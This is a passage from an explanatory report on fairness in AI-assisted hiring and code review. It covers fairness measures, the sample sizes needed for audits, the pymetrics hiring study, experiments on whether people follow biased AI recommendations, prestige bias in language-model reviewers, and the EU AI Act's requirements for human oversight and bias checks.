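Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They show that if a small margin of error is acceptable, many models can have nearly equal error rates and predictive values even when base rates differ moderately. In the example above, if 45 people in group B were qualified instead of 20, the same program would select 47 people from that group, and 77% of those selected would be qualified. Few employers would worry about the difference between 77% and 80%.

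This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that their conditions can be approximately met only if base rates are approximately equal or predictions are approximately perfect. A team should therefore measure the gap in base rates before deciding that it faces a dilemma. The gap between 50 and 20 qualified people is clearly large enough to create one.

The theorems also take the base rates as given. If "qualified" means "rated highly by a past manager", prejudiced ratings may account for part of the difference in base rates between the groups. A program could then have equal error rates when checked against those ratings and still repeat the managers' prejudice. No measure that uses the ratings can detect this, because it treats them as correct.

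The right measure depends on what happens after the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since missing someone is the serious mistake. For detention, it suggests equal false-positive rates, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor who reads a risk score and applies one threshold to everybody needs the score to be calibrated. A hiring shortlist is most like the screening test, but the employer can't easily measure its false negatives, which is a practical reason to begin with selection rates.

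Some remedies for group disparities introduce code bias, as defined in the previous section. In a simulation with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* equalises the groups' false-positive rates by lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30. Two people with the same score can then get different answers because of their group, and a metamorphic test would flag the program. A team that wants to pass both kinds of test has to change how the score is calculated, for example by dropping the gap penalty.

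### How many people a test needs

Even when everyone agrees on a measure, a small sample may not show whether a program meets it. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, equivalent to the one that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) give in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates are r₁ and r₂. A tester needs 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group, to tell a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%. Other common versions of the formula give slightly more, so 390 is a good round figure. Telling 50% from 45% takes about four times as many people.

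With only 50 people in each group, a test would detect the ten-point difference about one time in six. An employer that ran this test could truthfully report "no significant bias", but the result would mean very little. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's review of its own software for approving medical treatment, handles this better by treating any comparison with less than 80% power as inconclusive.

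Testing for differences in error rates usually takes more data. For a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that testing for a difference in true-positive rates (the share of qualified people selected) took about 1.6 times as many people as testing selection rates. Only qualified people count towards the true-positive rate, so in a group where one person in five is qualified, finding 385 of them takes more than 1,900 applicants.

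Groups that combine attributes are smaller still. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits medical risk models, estimates that detecting a gap of 0.05 in its error measure takes roughly 8,000 people per group. Its simulation gives only 73% power at that size, so the true requirement is higher. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. For the smallest subgroups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the evidence may never be conclusive, however large the observed gap. A reviewer may learn more by reading the 30 cases than by calculating a rate.

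### Hiring algorithms in real use

Testers may also be tempted to combine data from many jobs to get a larger sample. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of real hiring, shows the danger. It uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company couldn't edit or veto the research.

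Applicants play 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, planning and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations, as pymetrics does when it reports its own results. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. The researchers treated the rest as very likely rejected, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and nobody could review them all by hand.

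With all the positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, and US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how combined figures can hide disparities. Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. Each group has 120 recommendations out of 200, so the overall ratio is 1, but the ratio in finance is 0.67.

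Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found such disparities against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could test and against Asian applicants in 5.32%. These figures are corrected for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions, and without the correction they would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

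The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. (Stanford HAI's summary gives these as percentages of applicants, but the paper's figures for applicants are 30.70% and 18.53%.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group for each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

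The models did not use names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Something in the gameplay evidently still differed between racial groups, so a proxy can reveal an attribute without resembling it. The true number of disparities may well be higher, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the researchers tested every position where at least 30 applicants had given theirs. A sample of 30 is far too small to detect a moderate difference reliably.

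The study measured only selection rates. It had no data on how well anyone did the job, so it couldn't be used to compare the models' error rates or predictive value across groups. A disparity also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The data come from one company's games and end in 2022, so they don't describe the language models that now read résumés.

### Rejected everywhere

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally hope for a different decision from the next, but may not get a separate chance if both employers use the same vendor. In the pymetrics data, 42 models served more than one company. Even when the models differed, they drew on the same gameplay, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days.

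Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If the models had decided independently for each position, at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average and also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten.

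Some of the repeated rejection could reflect real differences between applicants. A person poorly suited to office work might be rejected by four companies that share no software. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability and acknowledge that this limits the finding. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that might make employers agree about real applicants. The comparison therefore can't show that the shared vendor caused the pattern.

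A simulation provides better evidence that these applicants weren't simply unemployable. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people, each of whom got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An employer that tests only its own vacancies can't see any of this, because it doesn't know where else its applicants have applied.

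### What toolkits automate

The measures are relatively easy to calculate. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 13 free software libraries, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. All of them can measure bias. Four, such as Aequitas, only detect it, while the others also include methods for reducing it, which can reweight the training data so that each group counts fairly, constrain the model while it learns, or change its answers afterwards. Some libraries also supply sample datasets.

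An automatic repair can satisfy a measure without making the decisions fairer. Das and colleagues describe a method that equalises selection rates by randomly changing some of a model's answers. In the earlier example, the program selected 50 people from A and 32 from B. The method could equalise the rates by randomly accepting 18 of the 68 people rejected from B. Only 4 of those 68 are qualified, so on average about one of the 18 would be. The selection-rate ratio would rise to 1, but about three of the four qualified people would still be rejected.

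Das and colleagues found 204 public GitHub projects that used fairness libraries. About 71% were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials, and the rest addressed real problems. Importing a library doesn't prove that anyone tested for bias, since one project used a fairness library only to convert data into another format. In discussions about the libraries, users often struggled to understand what fairness meant in their situation, and asked which method to use and how to check the result. Companies' private code may differ, but interviews suggest that their practice is no more systematic.

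Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who build AI software. Three used explicit fairness measures, eleven relied on general performance measures such as accuracy, and twelve did little or no evaluation. One participant considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but accuracy can be the same for two groups that a program treats differently. The program that selected 50 people from A and 32 from B is right about 80 people in each group, so its accuracy is the same for both.

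Time pressure makes matters worse. Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake". De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, heard similar accounts from 22 people at a South American software company. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking by improvised methods, and professional testers had little part in it. Poor tools are also part of the problem. *Bita* (2025) describes fairness-testing software with broken dependencies and poor documentation, much of which assumes expert knowledge. But even with better software, a team would still have to decide which complaint to take most seriously. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises interviews with 33 practitioners, in which choosing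 a measure was one of the main difficulties.

### A bias review from specification to monitoring

De Souza Santos and colleagues list eight steps of fairness testing from earlier research. A team defines what fair behaviour would be, decides how to recognise a violation, obtains test cases, runs them, checks whether the tests are adequate, reports faults, repairs them and monitors the system. The list leaves out who decides how much disparity is acceptable. The shorter review below adds that decision.

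| Step | When | For the shortlisting function |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the measure | Before the agent writes any code | Compare selection rates, and set a ratio below which the function needs a new justification or a change |
| Name the affected groups | In the specification | Women and men, parents, carers, people who have had a long illness, and combinations such as older women |
| Test before release | In staging | Run the function on past applications, with and without each scoring rule |
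| Monitor outcomes | From the first vacancy onwards | Count applications and shortlisted applicants by group, for each type of job |
| Record who accepted the trade-off | At release and after each change to the rules | Name the person, the remaining disparity, the reason for accepting it and the date of the next review |

The team should choose the measure before it sees any results, because otherwise it can pick whichever one the program passes. Testing the program with and without each rule shows where a disparity comes from. For the 200 applicants with six years' experience, removing the gap penalty raises the shortlist from 90 men and 60 women to 100 of each. If the employer has no evidence that people with gaps do the job worse, it loses nothing by removing the rule.

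An employer with 60 applicants per vacancy has too small a sample to test each vacancy reliably, but an average across the whole company may hide a serious disparity in one department, the kind of masking that Bommasani and colleagues found. A reasonable compromise is to combine vacancies for the same type of job that use the same scoring rules, and also look at the figures for each vacancy. If even the combined group is too small, the employer should report the result as inconclusive.

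People who understand hiring should help choose the measure, but they may need more support than a dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how an invented recommendation system treated different groups. Forty-two of the 70 correctly identified the worst-off group for an attribute they had chosen. But after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43% on a test of how it and its measures worked. Their confidence was more closely related to their prior familiarity with fairness measures than to their understanding of the ones in the dashboard. Time spent on the tasks was the only significant predictor of finding the right group.

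The measures are easy to misread. Verheyden and colleagues warn that people may wrongly take a high selection-rate ratio as a sign of fairness, but by the paper's definition, a ratio close to 1 means that a group is selected at nearly the same rate as the most favoured group. They recommend short comprehension questions in the dashboard. An employer could also show actual cases, such as the two applicants who scored 12 and 9, next to the percentages.

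When base rates differ substantially, the impossibility results mean that somebody will have a legitimate complaint, so the record at the end matters. Ten of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed had no official documentation of fairness requirements, so nobody could later find out whether a disparity was a decision or an oversight. The person who signs the record should have the authority to change the rule, and is usually someone in recruitment rather than the developer who merged the code.

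## Do human reviewers correct biased AI recommendations?

A bias review can miss a disparity, and the employer then depends on a recruiter to notice the problem in the shortlisting function's scores and overrule them. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them recommendations from a biased AI and recording whom they choose. Participants mostly followed some of the AI's bias and sometimes added their own. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better, producing more balanced lists than the AI they were using.

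### When people know that the AI discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender.

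The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would be in the top 30% on each task. The discriminatory models used sex and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out sex and nationality, which reduced accuracy from 0.917 to 0.845 for lending and from 0.913 to 0.845 for hiring. A model that rejected everybody would have an accuracy of about 0.70. The researchers had first tried to correct the models with AI Fairness 360 but couldn't get satisfactory results for both attributes at once. "Fair" therefore means only that the models didn't use sex or nationality, and income or education could still act as a proxy for either.

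Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory AI's grades. The discriminatory AI strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

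Participants followed the two AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe a reluctance to take the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary, says that people were "just as likely" to follow either kind of AI, which could suggest that they obeyed both.

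The advice still had some effect. The researchers' regression estimates imply that, without AI, participants chose a woman over a similar man about 54% of the time. German participants chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian participants had almost no preference. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI, under which Italians' chances of being chosen also fell.

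The effect of nationality is better supported than the effect of sex. In a fuller report on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) found that the AI's grades for sex only marginally influenced choices, whereas its grades for nationality clearly shifted them towards Germans.

Participants also had their own preferences. When asked beforehand, only 17% said sex was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said nationality was. These preferences affected their choices about as strongly with the fair AI as with no AI, and German participants still favoured Germans. The researchers therefore say that people overrode the fair AI to follow their own preferences. However, there was no sign that the fair AI made this worse, for example by giving people a neutral score that they could adjust towards the group they preferred.

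Ignoring the AI cost participants money. Lenders with the discriminatory AI got back an average of 109.8 points and would have got 119.8 by following it. With the fair AI, they got 107.2 and would have got 114.9. The models were trained on these same applicants and not tested on others, so the gains from following them are probably overstated. But participants without AI did no better than chance. Age, income and education are poor predictors of how fast a stranger can add, so the professionals had hardly any chance to use their experience.

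In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A recruiter who is warned only that the AI may discriminate still has to work out whether to override it for a particular applicant. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions and checking the overrides for bias. An employer using the shortlisting function would then compare groups among the applicants recruiters put forward, as well as among those the function shortlisted.

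### When the candidates are equally good

People followed a biased AI much more closely in an experiment where they had little other information. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as computer systems analyst, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Of these people, 528 provided usable data. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, all men. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded any trial where a participant chose the fifth, so every valid answer contained either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

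The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and did not tell participants that some were biased. For the moderate bias, they copied the preference for white candidates that they had measured in three open language models, or reversed it. The table shows how often participants chose mostly white candidates in the 1,526 scenarios that remained after exclusions.

| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
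|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate preference for non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. When the AI favoured a group, participants did too, and they reproduced moderate bias almost exactly.

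Participants had to choose three people, so even those who took every recommendation from an AI that recommended only white candidates had to add a non-white one. A white majority 90% of the time means that each white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each non-white candidate about a 55% chance. The ratio of these rates is 0.58, compared with about 1 without AI. That is well below the 0.8 threshold in US guidance, though the advantage for white candidates is smaller than the nine-to-one that the 90% figure might suggest.

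Distrusting the AI did little to reduce its influence. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose mostly white candidates for a high-status job when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly found no relation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Employers therefore can't learn how much an AI influences their recruiters by asking them.

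Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. Participants who took the test before screening résumés chose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, for example, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. Test order seemed to matter overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies running a larger trial, but not yet buying the training.

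Participants probably followed the AI more in the American experiment than in the European one because the candidates were so evenly matched that a recommendation could settle the choice. They also had little time and no warning. Neither experiment compared people who had received a warning with people who hadn't, and the two differ in too many other ways to show whether the European warning helped. Real shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, which makes the American result more worrying.

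### Do explanations help?

An explanation might help a recruiter spot a bad AI recommendation, or it might make the recommendation more persuasive. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested this with 294 people acting as hiring managers. Each participant chose between candidates in 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendations, then another 20 alone. Each candidate's profile had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In every phase, 14 of the pairs contained a man and a woman. For these pairs, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others. About half the participants also saw counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the recommendation, such as a higher education score for the other candidate.

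Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. When asked what they had noticed about the AI, only eight of the 294 mentioned any systematic bias. The question was optional and didn't mention bias, so a few more may have noticed it without reporting it. But the pattern was extreme. If men and women were equally likely to be the better candidate, an AI that ignored sex would favour the same sex in all 14 pairs only about once in 8,000 sessions. An on-screen count of how often the AI favoured each sex would have made the bias obvious to people judging one pair at a time.

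The explanations did seem to affect what people did after the AI was gone. Kuhl and Bush compared choices between equally qualified men and women before and after the AI phase. Participants who had seen no explanations moved towards the sex the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations moved towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations may have provoked people into resisting the AI, which would replace one bias with another. Only 130 participants had suitable pairs in both phases, or 31 to 37 in each group, and nobody had predicted the reversal, so the finding needs to be replicated.

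The explanations were also untrue. Sex decided every recommendation between a man and a woman, but the explanation always named a qualification on which the rejected candidate had scored lower. These explanations were plausible, but giving the real reason might have had a different effect. The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closer to testing accurate explanations, because its discriminatory AI displayed a separate grade for each applicant's sex and nationality. Participants could see when an Italian applicant lost marks for being Italian, and the grade still influenced their choices.

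### Recruiters who improved on a biased AI

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters doing their normal work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. They analysed 58,765 vacancies that the recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through these recommendations first or go straight to searching the database. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and sex.

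Kaya and Bogers calculated the selection-rate ratio of women to men, counting everyone with a CV online.

| Who made the selection | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

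The most reliable comparison is within the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list. In these, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Recruiters moved the result towards balance, though women remained underrepresented.

It is less certain that recruiters did better with the AI than without it. They chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different kinds of job. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified, so a fair search for electricians will produce a low figure if few women in the database are electricians. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, but candidates on the more balanced lists were no less likely to reply positively.

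Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement to closer attention. Where recruiters had looked at the AI's list, the ratio was 0.73 among the candidates they saw, 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse list, consciously or not, but this is less plausible because the system hid each candidate's sex. Recruiters may instead have valued different parts of a CV from the ones the AI relied on.

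The way the work was organised may matter as much. Participants in the three experiments could choose only between the candidates they were shown, whereas Jobindex's recruiters could also look for people the AI had left out. The candidates they found this way were their most balanced group. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, which also suggests that the process mattered more than having especially fair-minded staff. If the shortlisting function gives a recruiter only the applicants who scored 10 or more, the recruiter can't reconsider one who scored 9. An employer could let recruiters search the rejected applications too, and give them time to do it.

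However, people can still make biased choices from a balanced AI-generated list. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. Gender bias fell in some professions but persisted in others, where people had strong preferences.

### Bias among people who review code

Code reviewers usually know whose work they are judging. In a 2017 study of GitHub, Terrell and colleagues inferred many developers' gender by matching their accounts to social-media profiles. Overall, projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's. But among people new to a project whose profiles made their gender apparent, men's pull requests were accepted more often. That reversal suggests bias, though people who make their gender visible may differ in other ways from those who don't.

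In a study published in 2022, Murphy-Hill and colleagues examined a subtler outcome at Google called pushback, which is conflict that seems unnecessary to a change's author while a reviewer is holding up the change. Women had 21% higher odds of facing it than men. Compared with white engineers, the odds were 54% higher for Black engineers, 42% higher for Asian engineers and 15% higher for Hispanic or Latino engineers. Older engineers faced more pushback than younger ones. If men faced pushback in 10% of reviews, 21% higher odds would mean about 12% for women, a small difference in any one review that becomes considerable over a career. The study compared existing reviews and could not give reviewers identical code under different names, so it can't rule out every other explanation.

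Hiding the author's name is the obvious remedy, and Google has tried it in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers. Reviewers paid less attention to differences in rank, but they could often guess who had written the code, which isn't surprising in a team where everyone knows who is working on what. Anonymity also made it harder to settle a question by talking to the author directly, so the researchers recommended a way to reveal the name when necessary. The trial mainly tested whether anonymous review was practical, and it didn't establish whether hiding names reduces pushback against particular groups.

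Anonymous review seems most promising where reviewers don't already know the author, as with a newcomer to an open-source project. It can't hide everything, though. Jobindex concealed names and photographs, but its recruiters still contacted women at a lower rate than men when they worked without the AI.

### Do AI reviewers treat authors differently?

AI reviewers may respond to a programmer's name or employer, but the direct evidence on code is weak. In the pilot study by Janzen and colleagues, they approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%. But the 1,067 reviews covered only 97 pieces of code, with 11 reviews for each, so a few unusual submissions could account for much of the gap. The study also doesn't show that the reviewers could identify who wrote the code, so they may have been responding to something in the code that the quality measures didn't detect.

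Janzen and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which an AI wrote code from prompts with stereotypically male or female wording, some of them signed "Jack" or "Sarah". An AI reviewer given a male persona approved code from the female-style prompts slightly more often, but the difference was barely statistically significant. With a female or neutral persona, the difference was not significant. The wording of the prompts also changed the length and structure of the code, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of the author's identity.

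A clean test would keep the work the same and change only the author, and researchers have done this with scientific papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had language models review papers while varying the authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history. The models consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and publication history could affect the decision on borderline papers, while gender had a smaller effect that appeared only in some models. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers. The models could tell good papers from bad ones but still gave higher ratings when a paper carried the name of a leading male author or an elite institution.

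Macharla Vasu and colleagues also examined the probability that a model assigned to each possible score, and found that this bias was stronger in the probabilities than in the final scores. A model might give two papers a 6, for example, but come much closer to giving one of them a 7. A team that checks only whether its AI reviewer approved or rejected a change could therefore miss a bias that matters when a decision is close.

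If AI code reviewers behave the same way, a contributor from a famous company may get an easier review than a student who submits the same code. Removing the author's name, employer and profile before the AI reviews the code would take little effort and would probably work better than it does with human reviewers, because the AI is less likely to know who is working on what. Comments and coding style could still reveal who some authors are. Telling the model to be fair is a poor substitute because, as *Prestige over merit* notes, such instructions often reduce bias only superficially.

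### From hiring experiments to code review

None of the hiring and lending experiments involved code. If an AI reviewer reports that a function crashes on an empty list, an engineer can run the function to check, but a recruiter has no such test for an applicant. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how reviewers handle faults they can easily reproduce.

They are more relevant when several answers look acceptable, such as which of two working fixes to merge or whether a scoring rule is reasonable. The engineer is then much like someone choosing between equally qualified candidates, and the AI's suggestion may determine the choice. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues showed that AI advice can steer engineers too. But nobody appears to have tested whether an AI reviewer that is harsher on some authors makes the next human reviewer harsher on them as well.

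The results apply most directly to AI-assisted decisions about developers, such as hiring or rating an engineer. Computer systems analyst was one of the jobs in the American experiment, and apart from a job's status, the occupation made little difference to the results. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over, since people followed the AI anywhere from barely more than chance to almost always, depending on the set-up. A manager who has worked with an engineer for years has evidence that the participants lacked. That may make the manager less dependent on the AI, but it leaves more room for the manager's own preferences, and even a fair AI did not remove participants' preferences in the European experiment.

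A company can look for these problems in its own records by comparing how often human and AI reviewers approve changes from different groups of authors, how many rounds of review each group goes through and how long its members wait. A single team will rarely have enough authors for a reliable comparison, even if they have submitted hundreds of pull requests, so the company would need to combine data from teams that do similar work. It would also need to compare changes of similar size and difficulty.

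## What does the law require of human oversight and bias checks?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring a person to review AI-written code before a company merges it. Legal duties depend mainly on what the finished software does. The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as "high-risk", including recruitment, school admissions and credit scoring. A coding assistant is not on the list. But if it writes a tool that uses AI to sort job applicants, that tool can be high-risk, and the company that builds the tool takes on many duties.

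### Which tools count as high-risk

The employment category covers tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. One European Commission example is a firm that uses AI to screen CVs or generate shortlists for apprenticeships. A tool normally stays in the category even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The test is whether its scores, shortlists or rankings meaningfully shape access to a job, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidance. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already completed. Converting CVs to a common layout might count as such a task, but scoring them would not.

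The category also covers AI that decides promotions or dismissals, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or evaluates their performance. An AI code reviewer that reports a bug does none of these things, but a system that ranks engineers by how many bugs the reviewer finds in their work is probably covered.

The Act might not apply to the shortlisting function. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that follows rules people alone have defined. The function simply adds and subtracts points, but an AI chose its rules, so its status is unclear. The Act would cover a version that learned from past hiring decisions or used a language model to read CVs.

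Discrimination law applies in either case. In the EU, a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employer would struggle to defend a penalty for employment gaps without evidence that people who have them do the job worse.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start date for employment tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Tools already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore launch a shortlisting tool in November 2027 and never come under these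 rules, as long as it did not significantly change the design. The exemption may discourage companies from redesigning unfair tools, since a significant change would make all the duties apply.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, appoints the overseers. The article lists what they must be able to do, and the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page qualifies the list with "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below suggests what each ability would take in practice.

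| An overseer must be able to | A recruiter using the shortlisting tool would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | An explanation of each scoring rule, and shortlisting rates by group |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and figures on how often recruiters depart from the scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | To know that a 9 includes a three-point penalty for a gap |
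| Disregard or override the output | Access to low-scoring applications and the authority to restore them |
| Intervene or stop the system | A way to halt rejections before they go out |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every rejection, so a human on the loop may be enough. It also doesn't require proof that overseers catch mistakes. The provider has to help them "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, participants knew that their AI discriminated, but it still influenced them.

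In *Better together*, a legal analysis of the Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find that the provider chooses most of the technical oversight measures but may know little about where the system will operate. A provider might not know, for example, that many of a customer's applicants are returning from parental leave. The deployer knows the setting but mostly carries out the provider's measures. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the two should work out suitable measures together before the system is first used, although the Act does not explicitly require this.

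The 2026 amendments strengthened cooperation when a customer turns a general tool into a high-risk one. The customer becomes the new provider, and the original provider must give it documentation, tell it about known limitations and provide access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendments also relaxed the general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

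### What the Act adds on data and deployers

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a system doesn't learn from data, these duties apply only to the test data. The test data for a tool with a gap penalty would therefore need to include enough people who have had gaps. The Act does not specify a fairness measure or a maximum disparity, so the company has to decide both.

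Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive, as it does data on health and religion but not sex or age. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed deployers, as well as providers, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed it. The article does not require deployers to process this data, so an employer that never checks its shortlists by race does not breach it.

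Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the data that goes into the system, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, tell the provider about serious problems, suspend use if the system presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

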